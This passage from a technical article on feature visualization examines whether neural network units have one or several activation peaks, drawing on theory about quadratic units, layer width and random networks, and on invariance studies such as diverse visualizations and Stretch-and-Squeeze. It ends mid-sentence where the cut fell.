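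The size of this effect varied with the method of turning photographs into codes. With one method, each step from the worst to the middle to the best photographs raised the final activation of output units by about 0.35 times the activation produced by the best photograph. With the other, each step raised it by about 0.06 times that activation. So even when random starts agree closely on the final activation, a better start may lead to a considerably higher one.

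The random searches may have run out of time rather than getting stuck on lower peaks, since each one could test only 10,000 images. An earlier version of the paper, *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, reports that searches with worse starts improved just as much over their starting level, and interprets this as a sign that they weren't trapped. It also reports that, on a simple model with a known best image, XDream essentially found that image in most cases.

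The choice of algorithm also affected how high the activations were. Xiao and Kreiman tried two alternatives to the standard one, and both reached higher activations in the later layers and lower activations in the earlier layers. The standard algorithm therefore had not found the most activating images for the later layers, however closely its images from different random starts agreed.

They also blended pairs of solutions from different random populations. In the two deepest layers they tested, the halfway image activated the unit less than either solution did, though still more than most photographs. The images that strongly activate the unit may form separate groups, or a single curved group with the halfway image outside it.

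In a more recent study, searches from different random starts agreed on the kind of image but not on its details. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran five searches for each of seven regions of the visual cortex, looking for images that would excite that region. They used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain scans from the activations of a video network, rather than recording from brains.

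For a region that responds to faces, all five searches produced eyes, noses or other facial features, in different arrangements. For a region that responds to motion, all five produced streaks, and for a region that responds to places, all five produced mostly parallel lines. Bladon and Bent conclude that the kind of image was stable for every region and only its geometry varied.

This is useful evidence, but it has several weaknesses:

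- Bladon and Bent judged the similarity by eye, and they could not always tell images for the two earliest visual regions apart.
- In the published grid of results, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face that their method had ever produced.
- Five searches are few. If one counts each kind of image as a single outcome, the Bayesian formulas give an expected total of two kinds and only a 60% probability that none is missing.
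- The target was a predicted average over 38 to 523 points on the cortex, minus the average over the rest of the cortex. A single unit may behave differently.

The activations were also a poor measure of how the images looked. The search with the highest predicted response for the face region did not clearly produce the most face-like image. Allowing color raised the predicted response only from 0.339 to 0.343, but it covered the face with fine, tinted texture. Searches with identical seeds also gave different results, because the graphics card's low-precision calculations were not exactly repeatable, but the results still looked like faces.

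Agreement can also depend on the target being maximized. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They compared the network's own channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used five random seeds for each target.

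Many of the autoencoder features gave consistent pictures. One produced a human figure across seeds at two of the three stages of noise removal examined. By contrast, one of the network's own channels produced butterfly shapes at one stage and noise that varied with the seed at two others. The searches raised this channel's activation to a peak of 11.7, compared with a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, and found strong responses to images that people can't interpret.

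The search settings also affected the results. One feature gave a muddy texture at first. With stronger jitter, rotation and scaling, and a penalty that kept the image's overall statistics normal, it gave a clear picture of cables, matching the photographs that activate it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that such measures help a search escape local maxima that make no sense to people. But jitter changes the function being maximized, so the muddy texture may still be a local maximum of the original response.

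Each search in this study began from an image that the network had generated while the researchers artificially strengthened the target feature, so the random seeds did not produce random starts in the sense of the 2009 experiment. For the human-figure feature, these starting images were mostly plain gray-blue, so the figure probably came from the search. But the starting images were also similar to one another, which makes agreement between the searches easier. Without such a starting image, the searches ended in high-frequency noise for every target the researchers tried while choosing their settings.

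## How a network's structure limits or multiplies peaks

Repeated searches can't prove that a unit has only one peak, because they can miss a high peak with a tiny basin. For some units, however, we can prove the number of peaks without searching. A linear unit has exactly one peak among inputs of a fixed norm, and the result for the next simplest kind of unit is almost as strong.

### Quadratic units have at most two peaks

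Quadratic units, like those of Berkes and Wiskott, add squares and products of pixel values to a linear part. Martínez proved in 1994 that a quadratic function on a ball has at most one local minimum that isn't the global minimum, as Wang, Song and Xia recount in *On local minimizers of generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021). Negating the function turns minima into peaks, so the same limit applies to peaks. *Difference of convex functions optimization algorithms (DCA)* (1996) states the limit for spheres too.

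The reason is fairly simple. One can always choose perpendicular patterns of norm 1 for which the products drop out, so that the response becomes

f(x) = Σᵢ (aᵢuᵢ² + 2bᵢuᵢ) + c

where uᵢ is the image's component along pattern i and a₁ is the largest of the numbers aᵢ, followed by a₂. At a peak on the sphere, the gradient must point straight toward or away from the center, since otherwise a small move along the sphere would raise the response. So there is a number λ for which aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ = λuᵢ for every i. This gives uᵢ = bᵢ/(λ − aᵢ), and the fixed norm then requires

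Σᵢ bᵢ²/(λ − aᵢ)² = ρ²

At the highest peak, λ is at least a₁. At any lower peak, λ lies between a₂ and a₁. If it were below a₂, the response would curve upward in two independent directions, and fixing the norm rules out only one of them. Between a₂ and a₁ the sum on the left is convex, so it equals ρ² at most twice. One of these solutions is a saddle point, so at most one can be a lower peak.

If a quadratic unit has no linear part, every local optimum is global, as Song, Liu and Xia (2021) proved in *On local minimizers of quadratically constrained nonconvex homogeneous quadratic optimization*. This is why the two peaks in the ring example were equally high. Including ties, a quadratic unit has at most two separate peaks, whether its images have 144 pixels or 150,000.

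The earlier unit with response u² + 0.2u reaches this limit, with peaks of 1.2 and 0.8. If the response is u² + βu and the norm is 1, the lower peak disappears once the linear coefficient β reaches 2. If the unit also responds to a second pattern nearly as strongly as to the first, as in the ring example with b = 0.9, the lower peak disappears once β reaches 0.2.

Random starts aren't necessary for quadratic units. Wang and colleagues report that an algorithm can find the lower optimum, or prove that there is none, in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the number of pixels.

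The limit of two peaks depends on restricting images to a sphere, though. For example, a response equal to the sum of the squared pixels, Σxᵢ², is constant on a sphere. If each pixel can instead vary between −1 and 1, every image whose pixels are all −1 or 1 is a peak. Song and colleagues found that with even one additional quadratic constraint on the image, a purely quadratic function can have infinitely many local optima that aren't global.

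Adding a layer also makes the problem much harder. A unit that squares the outputs of quadratic units computes a polynomial of degree four. *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2022) proves that deciding whether such a polynomial has any local minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Networks whose layers never get wider

For deeper units, the width of the layers can limit the number of peaks. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, studied networks that sort inputs into classes. The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it. They proved that every decision region is connected, so that a path inside it joins any two of its members, if the network meets three conditions:

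- The first hidden layer has no more units than the input has numbers, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The activation function is continuous, always increases and can produce any number. A leaky ReLU qualifies, but an S-shaped function does not, because its output is bounded.
- The weights of each hidden layer have full rank. In layers that never get wider, this means that no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the weights of other units in the same layer.

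S-shaped functions also work in networks with a single hidden layer. The condition on the weights is mild, because weights that break it exactly are extremely rare, even after training.

The theorem is about classes, but the same argument works for a single unit. Let y be the list of activations in the layer just below the unit, so that the response is w·y + c. The activations that produce a response above some level t satisfy w·y + c > t. They form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a half-space is connected. One can now trace this set back to the images:

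1. Undo the activation function. Because it always increases and reaches every number, each activation comes from exactly one weighted sum, and nearby activations come from nearby sums. The set may bend or stretch, but it stays in one piece.
2. Undo the weights. The layer below is at least as wide, so every list of weighted sums comes from some list of activations there. If the layer below is wider, each list of sums comes from a whole flat space of activations. These flat spaces are all parallel, so the set again stays in one piece.
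3. Repeat both steps for each lower layer until the set consists of images.

The result is the superlevel set of the unit at level t, and it is connected for every t.

This rules out a lower isolated peak. Suppose a peak had height 5 and some other image gave a response of 8. We could draw a small shell around the peak on which the response never exceeds, say, 4.9. The superlevel set at 4.95 would then contain the peak and the higher image but nothing on the shell between them, so it would be in two pieces.

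Such a unit has no peak if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Its response has no upper limit, and for smooth activation functions with a positive slope, its gradient is never zero. *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs* (2024) proves this for networks with full-rank weight matrices and layers that never get wider. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the activation functions, and none of these factors can turn a nonzero vector into zero. Like a linear unit, a unit in such a network has a peak only because the allowed images are bounded.

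Widening a layer makes the argument fail at its second step. Suppose a single number x feeds two leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.1 for negative numbers, and the response is L(x) + L(−x), which equals 0.9|x|. The response then exceeds any positive level in two separate regions, one for large positive x and one for large negative x. This happens because the two activations always lie on a bent line in the plane, and the half-space where their sum exceeds the level contains both ends of that line but not the middle.

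For the same reason, keeping every layer narrower than the input is not enough. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein give an example in which two inputs feed one unit, which feeds two more units. The decision region is two half-planes with a gap between them.

### What changes when the norm is fixed

The theorem covers the whole image space, but activation maximization usually searches only a sphere within it. A superlevel set can be connected in the whole space even if its intersection with the sphere consists of several separate pieces.

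A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this. Let each hidden unit cube one input, which is a function that always increases and reaches every number, and let the response be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁³ + 0.8x₂³

This network meets all three conditions. On the circle of norm 1, however, the image (1, 0) is a peak with a response of 1, and (0, 1) is a peak with a response of 0.8. Between them the response drops to about 0.62. A third peak, on the opposite side of the circle, has a negative response.

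If the norm can change, a path can go from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 0) without the response falling below 0.8. This path leaves the circle and reaches a norm of about 1.41 at (1, 1). So the two peaks are separate only because the norm is bounded.

The range of pixel values can have the same effect. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units whose decision region splits into two pieces inside a square. The paper notes that the example also works with leaky ReLUs. Pixel values in real images are bounded too, so narrow layers don't guarantee a single peak for them.

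### Flat-topped peaks in ReLU networks

An ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the input can't be recovered from an output of zero. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein show that this matters, using a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. The network meets their conditions on width and weights, but one of its decision regions is in two separate pieces.

One can treat the difference between this network's two class scores as the response of a single unit. When both inputs are zero or negative, the first hidden layer outputs only zeros, and the response is about 0.71. Raising either input slightly above zero lowers the response. If the second input keeps rising, the response falls to −1.41 and then rises without limit. Every other path to the higher responses also falls at least that low. The unit thus has a lower, flat-topped peak that covers a quarter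 of the plane. A search that starts there would never move, because the gradient is zero.

Flat areas can arise in these networks without finely tuned weights. Mathematicians often study landscapes with Morse theory, which works well when peaks, pits and passes are isolated points. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) proves that, for every architecture of depth two or more, a nonzero share of weight settings gives a function that violates the ReLU version of this requirement, and links the violations to flat areas. The paper conjectures that this share grows with depth.

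A weaker limit does apply to ReLUs. Beise and colleagues proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every separate piece of a decision region extends to infinity. The result also covers any continuous activation function that always increases, even if its output is bounded, and later layers may be wider than earlier ones. A network this narrow can't have an isolated peak, because the inputs around the peak that score above a level just below its height would form a small, bounded piece. The quarter-plane above is allowed because it extends to infinity.

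*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by studying level sets. It proves that networks with two or more inputs and no layer wider than the input cannot approximate a function that has a bounded piece of a level set, however many layers they have. The proof first replaces the activation functions with nearly identical invertible ones and slightly adjusts the weight matrices to make them invertible too. The hidden layers then bend and stretch the input space without folding it. A level set is a flat sheet in the last hidden layer, and tracing it back to the input gives a surface that never closes up.

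With a single hidden layer, one additional unit changes this only slightly. Grigsby and Lindsey proved in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) that a typical ReLU network with n inputs and one hidden layer of n + 1 units can have a bounded island, but at most one at almost any given level.

### Tests with one unit more than the input

Several experiments show the effect of this additional unit in trained networks. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein placed the points of one class in separate areas of a square and trained networks with a single hidden layer of leaky ReLUs to distinguish them from the other class. With two hidden units, the network learned connected regions and did little more than divide the square with a line. With three, it learned separate regions, and adding more units made this easier. The weights had full rank in every run.

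Johnson trained networks to distinguish a central cluster of points from a ring around it. A network with six hidden layers of two units each surrounded most of the cluster but could not close the boundary, leaving a narrow neck leading outward. A network with one layer of three units closed it easily. A closed boundary makes an isolated peak possible for a unit that measures how strongly an input belongs to the central class.

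Beise and colleagues repeated this kind of test with up to 20 inputs, training networks to separate points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one. They trained each of 24 combinations of input size, depth and width 100 times. Networks reached perfect accuracy only when their layers were wider than the input. Some of the wider networks with 8 or 20 inputs never reached it, so having enough units doesn't mean that training will find the solution.

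Narrow networks can also connect images in unexpected ways. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein rotated a single handwritten "1" to create two classes, one of nearly upright digits and one of digits tilted clearly to the left or right. They used 784 hidden units for 784 pixels, so their theorem guaranteed that the tilted class was connected.

In one experiment, a path of gradually changing images connected a digit tilted to one side with a digit tilted to the other. The path had two straight segments, each blending one of the tilted digits into the same nearly upright digit, which had been altered slightly so that the network misclassified it. The network labeled every image checked along the path as tilted, with high confidence, although many of them looked upright. The images that strongly activate a unit could likewise form one connected set that still includes several kinds of image.

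### Why modern image classifiers escape these limits

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes color images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 responses, or 802,816 numbers, which makes it more than five times as wide as the input. The network also uses ordinary ReLUs.

A unit in the first layer is still linear before its ReLU, so it has one peak when the norm is fixed. The theorem on connected regions no longer applies to units in higher layers, so the network's width doesn't prevent them from having several peaks, though this doesn't show that they do.

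ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows that a ResNet with only one unit in each hidden layer can approximate essentially any function if it has enough layers. An ordinary network can do the same with one hidden layer that is wide enough. So with enough units, a network's structure sets no upper limit on the number of peaks, and the number depends on the weights.

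### How many peaks random weights produce

Averaging over random weights is one way to find out what wide layers do without training. Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, did this assuming infinitely wide layers and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. The inputs lie on a sphere, so his results directly concern images of fixed norm.

He counted critical points, which are inputs where the slope along the sphere is zero. They can be peaks, minima or saddle points, and his formulas for the counts have the same form for each kind. The formulas depend on a function κ. If s is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, κ(s) is the correlation between the network's responses to them after one hidden layer, over random draws of the weights. After L hidden layers, the correlation is κ applied L times to s.

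The important number is the slope κ′(1), which measures how quickly the responses to two nearly identical inputs drift apart. Each layer multiplies this drift by κ′(1), and the expected number of peaks depends on whether the factor is below, equal to or above 1:

| κ′(1) | Expected number of peaks in a deep network |
|---|---|
| below 1 | approaches a constant |
| exactly 1 | about A (L/η)^(d/2) |
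| above 1 | about A (κ′(1)^L / (η(κ′(1) − 1)))^(d/2) |

Here d is the dimension of the sphere, which is one less than the number of pixels, and η is κ′(1)/κ″(1). The constant A doesn't depend on the activation function or the depth.

Di Lillo tested the formulas with the bell-shaped activation function exp(−az²/2), where z is the weighted sum that a unit receives. Without biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums), this function has

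κ′(1) = a²/(1 + 2a)

which is 1/3 for a = 1, exactly 1 for a = 1 + √2, and 9/7 for a = 3. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 2, each additional layer with a = 3 therefore multiplies the expected number of peaks by 9/7, and ten layers multiply it by about 12. In simulations with 1,000 units per layer, the counts closely matched this prediction up to a depth of about 40. Beyond that, the simulation could no longer represent the finest detail.

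The growth is much faster in image space. For 784 pixels, d is 783, so each additional layer with a = 3 multiplies the expected number of peaks by (9/7)^391.5, or about 5 × 10⁴². When κ′(1) is exactly 1, growth is only polynomial, but doubling the depth of an already deep network still multiplies the expected number by about 10¹¹⁸.

These counts include all peaks, however small, and the same function κ gives some idea of how much they matter. With a = 1, the responses to two perpendicular images have a correlation of 0.87 after one layer and 0.9986 after five. Such a network responds almost identically to every image, so its peaks are only slightly higher than their surroundings. With a = 3, the correlation settles at about 0.88 as depth increases. The response still varies from image to image, and this variation is spread across peaks that become more closely spaced with depth.

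Di Lillo's theorem doesn't cover ReLUs, because it requires a response whose slope changes smoothly, while a ReLU has a kink at zero. He therefore counted local maxima by computer, on grids of points covering an ordinary sphere. The averages below are for random networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units:

| Grid points | ReLU | tanh (S-shaped) | Bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 3.03 | 1.55 | 3.08 |
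| 12,288 | 9.71 | 1.56 | 3.17 |
| 196,608 | 31.80 | 1.66 | 3.10 |
| 3,145,728 | 93.48 | 1.58 | 4.82 |

The count for tanh hardly changes, while the count for ReLU roughly triples each time the grid becomes 16 times finer. Di Lillo suggests that a random ReLU network may have infinitely many critical points, but this could be true only with infinitely many units. A finite ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it has finitely many isolated peaks, and the count must eventually level off as the grid becomes finer.

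The finest grid also seems less reliable than the others. The count for the bell-shaped function should stay constant there too, but it jumps from about 3 to almost 5. This problem with the finest grid can't explain the growth for ReLU on the coarser ones. However, the counts don't show how prominent the maxima are, and many that appear only on a fine grid are probably tiny bumps. A search with reasonably large steps might skip most of them.

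### How training could remove or add peaks

Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the enormous peak counts for random networks may be a poor guide to the number in a trained unit. Training could make the landscape simpler or more complicated, depending on the task.

Training can remove a peak by strengthening the linear part of a response. In the example u² + βu with norm 1, raising β from 0.2 to 1 changes the heights of the two peaks from 1.2 and 0.8 to 2 and 0, and the lower peak disappears at β = 2. A deeper unit could lose peaks in a similar way if training made its gradient point in nearly the same direction for most images, as may have happened in the 2009 networks.

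Training can also add peaks when they help the network fit the data. The networks with three hidden units learned separate regions because the examples of one class lay in separate areas, and Johnson's network enclosed a cluster because points of the other class surrounded it. Similarly, a unit in an image classifier might develop two peaks if responding to two very different kinds of image helps the network classify them.

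Beise and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and two similar datasets, and reached perfect accuracy on the training images with layers much narrower than the input. Networks this narrow cannot have isolated peaks in the whole image space, so classifying the training digits evidently doesn't require any. This weakly supports Erhan and colleagues' idea that digits are simple enough for units to have one dominant pattern. The support is weak because separate peaks can still arise on a sphere, and a wider network may develop peaks that the task doesn't require.

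A more direct test would compare the same network before and after training, using the same random starts, step size and bound on the image. It would also have to measure how far the neuron's activation dips between the final images, because training could remove millions of tiny bumps while creating one new peak that matters.

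## Invariance: different images with the same response

A unit's response can have a single connected peak that contains very different images. In the ring example, the unit responds equally strongly to p and to its photographic negative −p, which are as far apart as two images of the same norm can be. Even an exact count of peaks therefore doesn't measure how much the images on one peak differ. Convolutional networks have a built-in source of such differences.

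### Pooling over positions

Many convolutional networks use pooling, which combines a filter's results at neighboring positions. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013) argues that the wiring of such a network determines which family of transformations it can tolerate, and that the trained filters determine how those transformations act.

Max pooling keeps only the largest of the neighboring results. If w₁, …, wₖ are shifted copies of one filter, each of norm 1, the response is

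f(x) = max(w₁·x, …, wₖ·x)

Among images of norm 1, the response reaches its maximum of 1 only when the image equals one of the shifted copies. Each shift produces an equally high peak, so a unit that pools over a 2-by-2 block of positions has four peaks.

Only the copy with the largest result affects the gradient, so a search ends at whichever copy best matches its random start. If each of four copies attracts a quarter of the starts, nine searches will all reach the same one only about once in 65,000 attempts. The nine resulting images might still look identical, because they differ by a shift of one pixel.

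How deep the dips are depends on how much neighboring copies overlap. To get from one copy to the next, a path must pass through an image that matches both equally well. The best such image lies halfway between them and gives a response of cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between the copies. For stripes that fill the filter and shift by one pixel, the results are:

| Stripes repeat every | Angle between neighboring copies | Lowest response on the best path |
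|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 180° | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 90° | 0.71 |
| 8 pixels | 45° | 0.92 |
| 20 pixels | 18° | 0.99 |

Coarse stripes therefore come close to a ridge, while the finest stripes give two completely separate peaks. Max pooling over a few fixed shifts never fully removes the dip between peaks. Adding the squared responses of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart removes it and produces the ring.

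The bound on the image matters here too. Suppose the filter detects a single bright dot. If the norm is fixed, two equally bright dots can each have only 71% of full contrast, so the response dips to 0.71 as one dot fades and the other brightens. If pixels only have to lie between 0 and 1, one can brighten the second dot fully before removing the first. The response then stays at its maximum throughout, and the peaks join into one connected region.

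Deeper units can have far more peaks, with much shallower dips between them. For example, a unit might add up ten pooled responses, each from a separate part of the image and each with four possible positions. Every combination of positions gives the same maximum response, so the unit has 4¹⁰ (about a million) peaks. A path between any two peaks can move one part at a time. Even if shifting a part by one pixel makes it perpendicular to the unshifted version, the response along this path never falls below √(9.5/10), or about 97%, of the maximum. For most purposes, the peaks form a single broad one, although moving all ten parts gives an image perpendicular to the original.

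### Tests with chosen transformations

In 2009, the year of the experiment with random starts, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested how well units tolerate particular transformations. They said that a unit "fires" when its response exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the unit fires for about 1% of random inputs. They then found inputs that activate the unit almost maximally, transformed them and counted how often it still fired. The invariance score is

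S = L / G

where L is the share of transformed inputs that make the unit fire and G is the share of random inputs that do. With G at 1%, a score of 100 means that the unit fires for every transformed input. A score of 1 means that it does no better than for random ones.

Some tests varied the position or orientation of striped patterns, called gratings. Others compared a patch of natural video, at 60 frames per second, with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. The videos showed objects shifting or turning, including rotation in depth, which is hard to imitate with a formula.

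Stacked autoencoders, similar to one of the two kinds of network Erhan and colleagues used, became only slightly more invariant with depth. To check that the effect was real, Goodfellow and colleagues trained 100 more copies of the best network at each depth. The deeper networks lost a little tolerance for shifts and gained more tolerance for rotation. Training settings mattered more than depth. Penalties on large weights and frequent activity raised the invariance score of a single-layer network from 25.9 to 32.4.

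The gains were larger in a convolutional deep belief network, which pools over 2-by-2 blocks:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a grating | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Orientation of a grating | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Shifts in natural video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth in natural video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Some of the gain on videos may come from the larger area that second-layer units cover. A pooling unit covers 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 by 31 in the second, so the same movement is smaller relative to the area a second-layer unit covers. This can't easily explain the first row, where the test covered a full range of grating positions.

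The grating test moves the stripes in small steps, so it also gives some evidence about connections between images. A score near 100 means that the unit fires at nearly every step along a path. But firing only requires a response above the threshold, which could be well below the maximum, so the response could dip considerably along a path that still gets a perfect score.

### Walking away from the preferred image

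Testing a unit with a chosen set of transformations can miss its invariance to others. Another approach starts at the unit's preferred image and looks for ways to change the image that barely reduce the response. In a talk in March 2010, Erhan described new tools for visualizing the "invariance manifold" of units in upper layers, which is the continuous family of images that produce nearly the same response in a unit. He called this work in progress, but reported that the manifolds were interpretable and could be used to compare ways of training a network before it sees labels.

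Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, which accompanies a 2010 paper on a variant of convolutional networks, extends a method by Berkes and Wiskott from quadratic units to any unit. Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* gives the steps:

1. Find the image x⁺ with the highest response on the sphere of norm 1.
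2. Compute the Hessian H at x⁺, which is the table of second derivatives of the response, and keep only the part that concerns directions along the sphere.
3. Find the direction w in which the response curves downward least.
4. Walk along the sphere through the images cos t · x⁺ + sin t · w, starting from t = 0.

Step 3 ranks the directions correctly, but the Hessian alone doesn't show how flat they are. The curvature of the response along the walk is wᵀHw − x⁺·∇f(x⁺), and the second term is the same in every direction. For the earlier response u² + bv², the curvature at p in the direction of q is 2b − 2, which is −0.2 when b = 0.9 and zero when b = 1 (the ring).

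For one unit in a network trained on small photographs, the preferred image was a patch of stripes that faded toward the edges. The five changes to this image that reduced the unit's response least were ones that shifted, rotated or rescaled the stripes. The change that reduced it most rotated the pattern's edges in opposite directions, so the response apparently depends on the edges being parallel. Units with random weights sometimes had striped preferred images too, but the changes that least reduced their responses were often messy. Stanford therefore attributes the cleaner invariances to training.

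This method follows a continuous path, so it is easy to check the response at each step. However, it chooses the direction from the curvature at a single point. The response may fall sharply a little farther along, and if the ridge of high response bends, a circular path will soon leave it. The method also can't find a second peak elsewhere.

### Equal responses to real images

Another approach compares images of real objects. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) shows the images of handwritten digits that most strongly activate individual units, chosen from images the networks had not trained on. The top images for one unit all contain a diagonal stroke, whichever digit they show. Random combinations of units gave groups of images that looked just as meaningful, so a shared feature among the top images is weak evidence that a unit specializes in it. According to the paper, such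 images also reveal invariance only for some inputs and leave the rest of the image space unexplained.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) found three different images that each produced an activation of exactly 2.5 in a third-layer unit of a face network. Each began as a training image that already produced an activation close to 2.5 and was then adjusted slightly. All three showed a wide-open mouth and open eyes, but other features, such as the eyebrows, varied.

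Equal responses to different images are weak evidence of invariance, because every unit responds equally to many images. A linear unit without a constant has one peak and no ridge along the top, yet it gives exactly half its maximum response to all images 60 degrees from that peak, and two of these can be 120 degrees apart. Images show that a unit has an unusually broad peak only if their responses are near the maximum and they differ more than images that bring a simple unit equally close to its maximum.

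### A varied batch of strongly activating images

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues search for several images at once and reward them for being different. They start from white noise and maximize

Σᵢ yᵢ + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where yᵢ is the unit's activation for image xᵢ, and P(xᵢ) is the probability of that image under a model of natural images. The last term contains the distance between the two most similar images, measured by the activations in the preceding layer. The numbers α and λ set the weight of natural appearance and variety. All images have the same norm.

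Maximizing the minimum distance between images, rather than the average, is important because it spreads them evenly around a ring. Maximizing the average distance would put half of an even number of images at one point and half at the opposite point.

Cadena and colleagues first tried this on a slightly imperfect model of a complex cell. The model responds to stripes in every position with more than 80% of its maximum response, but it responds most strongly to one position. Without the reward for variety, four of six searches ended at this best image. With the reward and a suitable λ, the six images covered all positions evenly. So when searches from random starts end at the same image, the neuron may still respond almost as strongly to many others.

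They then studied VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of trained weights. For each unit, they chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. In layer conv3_1, this at least doubled the minimum distance between the images for all 256 units, and increased it up to 100-fold for some. All 256 units were more invariant by this measure than units in the same network with random weights.

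The controls are necessary because even a linear unit responds at 90% of its maximum to a variety of images. Images 26 degrees from its peak reach that level, and six of them can all be about 39 degrees from one another. The 100-fold increase also needs some care because it is relative to the images found at λ = 0, so it can be enormous if ordinary searches nearly always reach the same image. Units with random weights could have small increases partly because their ordinary searches already reach different images.

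The layers from conv1_2 to conv3_4 contained two main kinds of invariance. Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others needed a shape at a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the image, but tolerated changes in color and size. Cadena and colleagues measured each kind with a ratio:

- For textures, they created an image twice as large as the unit's view and compared the unit's average activation for crops of it with that for the original batch.
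- For shapes, they averaged all 15 pairs of the six images, restored the norm and made the same comparison.

Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, especially in the conv3 layers. Later conv3 layers tolerated shifts less than earlier ones. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the images were less varied than in VGG-19, and almost no units responded to a texture regardless of its position. Pair averages still activated these units strongly. Both networks had learned to classify the same kind of photographs, so the invariances depend on the architecture as well as the task.

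The two measures also give some information about paths between images. A high score for pair averages means that the response is high halfway between the images, though it could dip elsewhere on the path. A low score doesn't prove that the peaks are separate, because averaging two shifted grids destroys the grid, while sliding one toward the other may preserve the response. The texture measure suits this case better because neighboring crops form a path of small shifts. But it is an average, so it can be high even if the response is weak at a few positions.

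### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, push the search for variety further with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It begins with a reference image x*, which activates the unit strongly, and pursues two goals:

- Stretch: maximize ‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x*)‖, where aₖ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in an earlier layer k. Layer 0 is the image itself.
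- Squeeze: minimize |f(x) − f(x*)|, the change in the unit's response.

The method compares images on each goal separately. It prefers an image if no other candidate is at least as good on both goals and better on one, and breaks ties in favor of the image whose response is closer to the reference. Like the genetic algorithm XDream, it evolves the inputs of an image generator, starting from random values. It tests 50 images per round for up to 500 rounds and needs no gradients, so in principle it could also work on real neurons.

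The main experiment used 77 output units of a robust ResNet-50, which had been trained on images altered slightly to mislead it. Each unit detects a class such as "cup". Tausani and colleagues generated the reference images with XDream, ran ten searches per unit, and applied the stretching directly to the pixels.

The resulting images activated the units 34% less than the reference images on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across units. Their mean distance from the references was 271, measured over 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest possible distance is √150,528, or 388, so a typical pixel value changed by about 70% of its full range. When the researchers instead looked for small changes that silence a unit, a distance of 72 was enough to reduce the response by 111%, to below zero. The region of strong responses evidently extends much further in some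 directions than in others.

### What a 34% loss allows

A 34% drop in response is too large to show that the images are at the same peak as the reference. A linear unit's response drops by 34% at an angle of 49 degrees from its only peak, so some of the variety could come from images partway down the same peak. The images could also lie on a separate, lower peak. In the earlier invented example with peaks of 1.2 and 0.8, moving from the higher peak to the lower one reduces the response by 33%. The lower peak is the most distant image of the same norm, so Stretch-and-Squeeze could find it and report it as an invariance, even though the response dips deeply between the two peaks.

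The images still activate the unit strongly compared with real photographs. A search stopped early once at least 90% of its current images activated the unit as strongly as the best of about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, even if they fell short of the higher response to the synthetic reference. About 63% of the searches reached the 500-round limit before meeting this condition, and their images produced an average of 85% of the best photograph's response.

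These figures suggest an explanation for the 34% loss. If the other searches ended at about the level of the best photograph, the overall average was about 90% of that level, and the references must have activated the neurons roughly 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph did. Part of the loss would then come from using an easier target, and part from searches that failed to reach it.

### What changes at different layers

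The kind of variation depended on where Tausani and colleagues stretched the image's representation. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and color, while stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or produced several copies of the object. For the robust network, a simple classifier identified the stretched layer from the pictures with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance.

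They also asked 25 people to identify such images, this time using photographs from 12 classes as references. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by noise, and participants chose one of the 12 classes. They recognized images from the robust network more often than those from a standard ResNet-50. They recognized the robust network's images best when the pixels had been stretched, and less well the deeper the stretched layer was. They recognized the standard network's images best when the late layer had been stretched, so the gap between the networks was narrower at that layer.

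Other image classifiers took the same test. Their average accuracy was:

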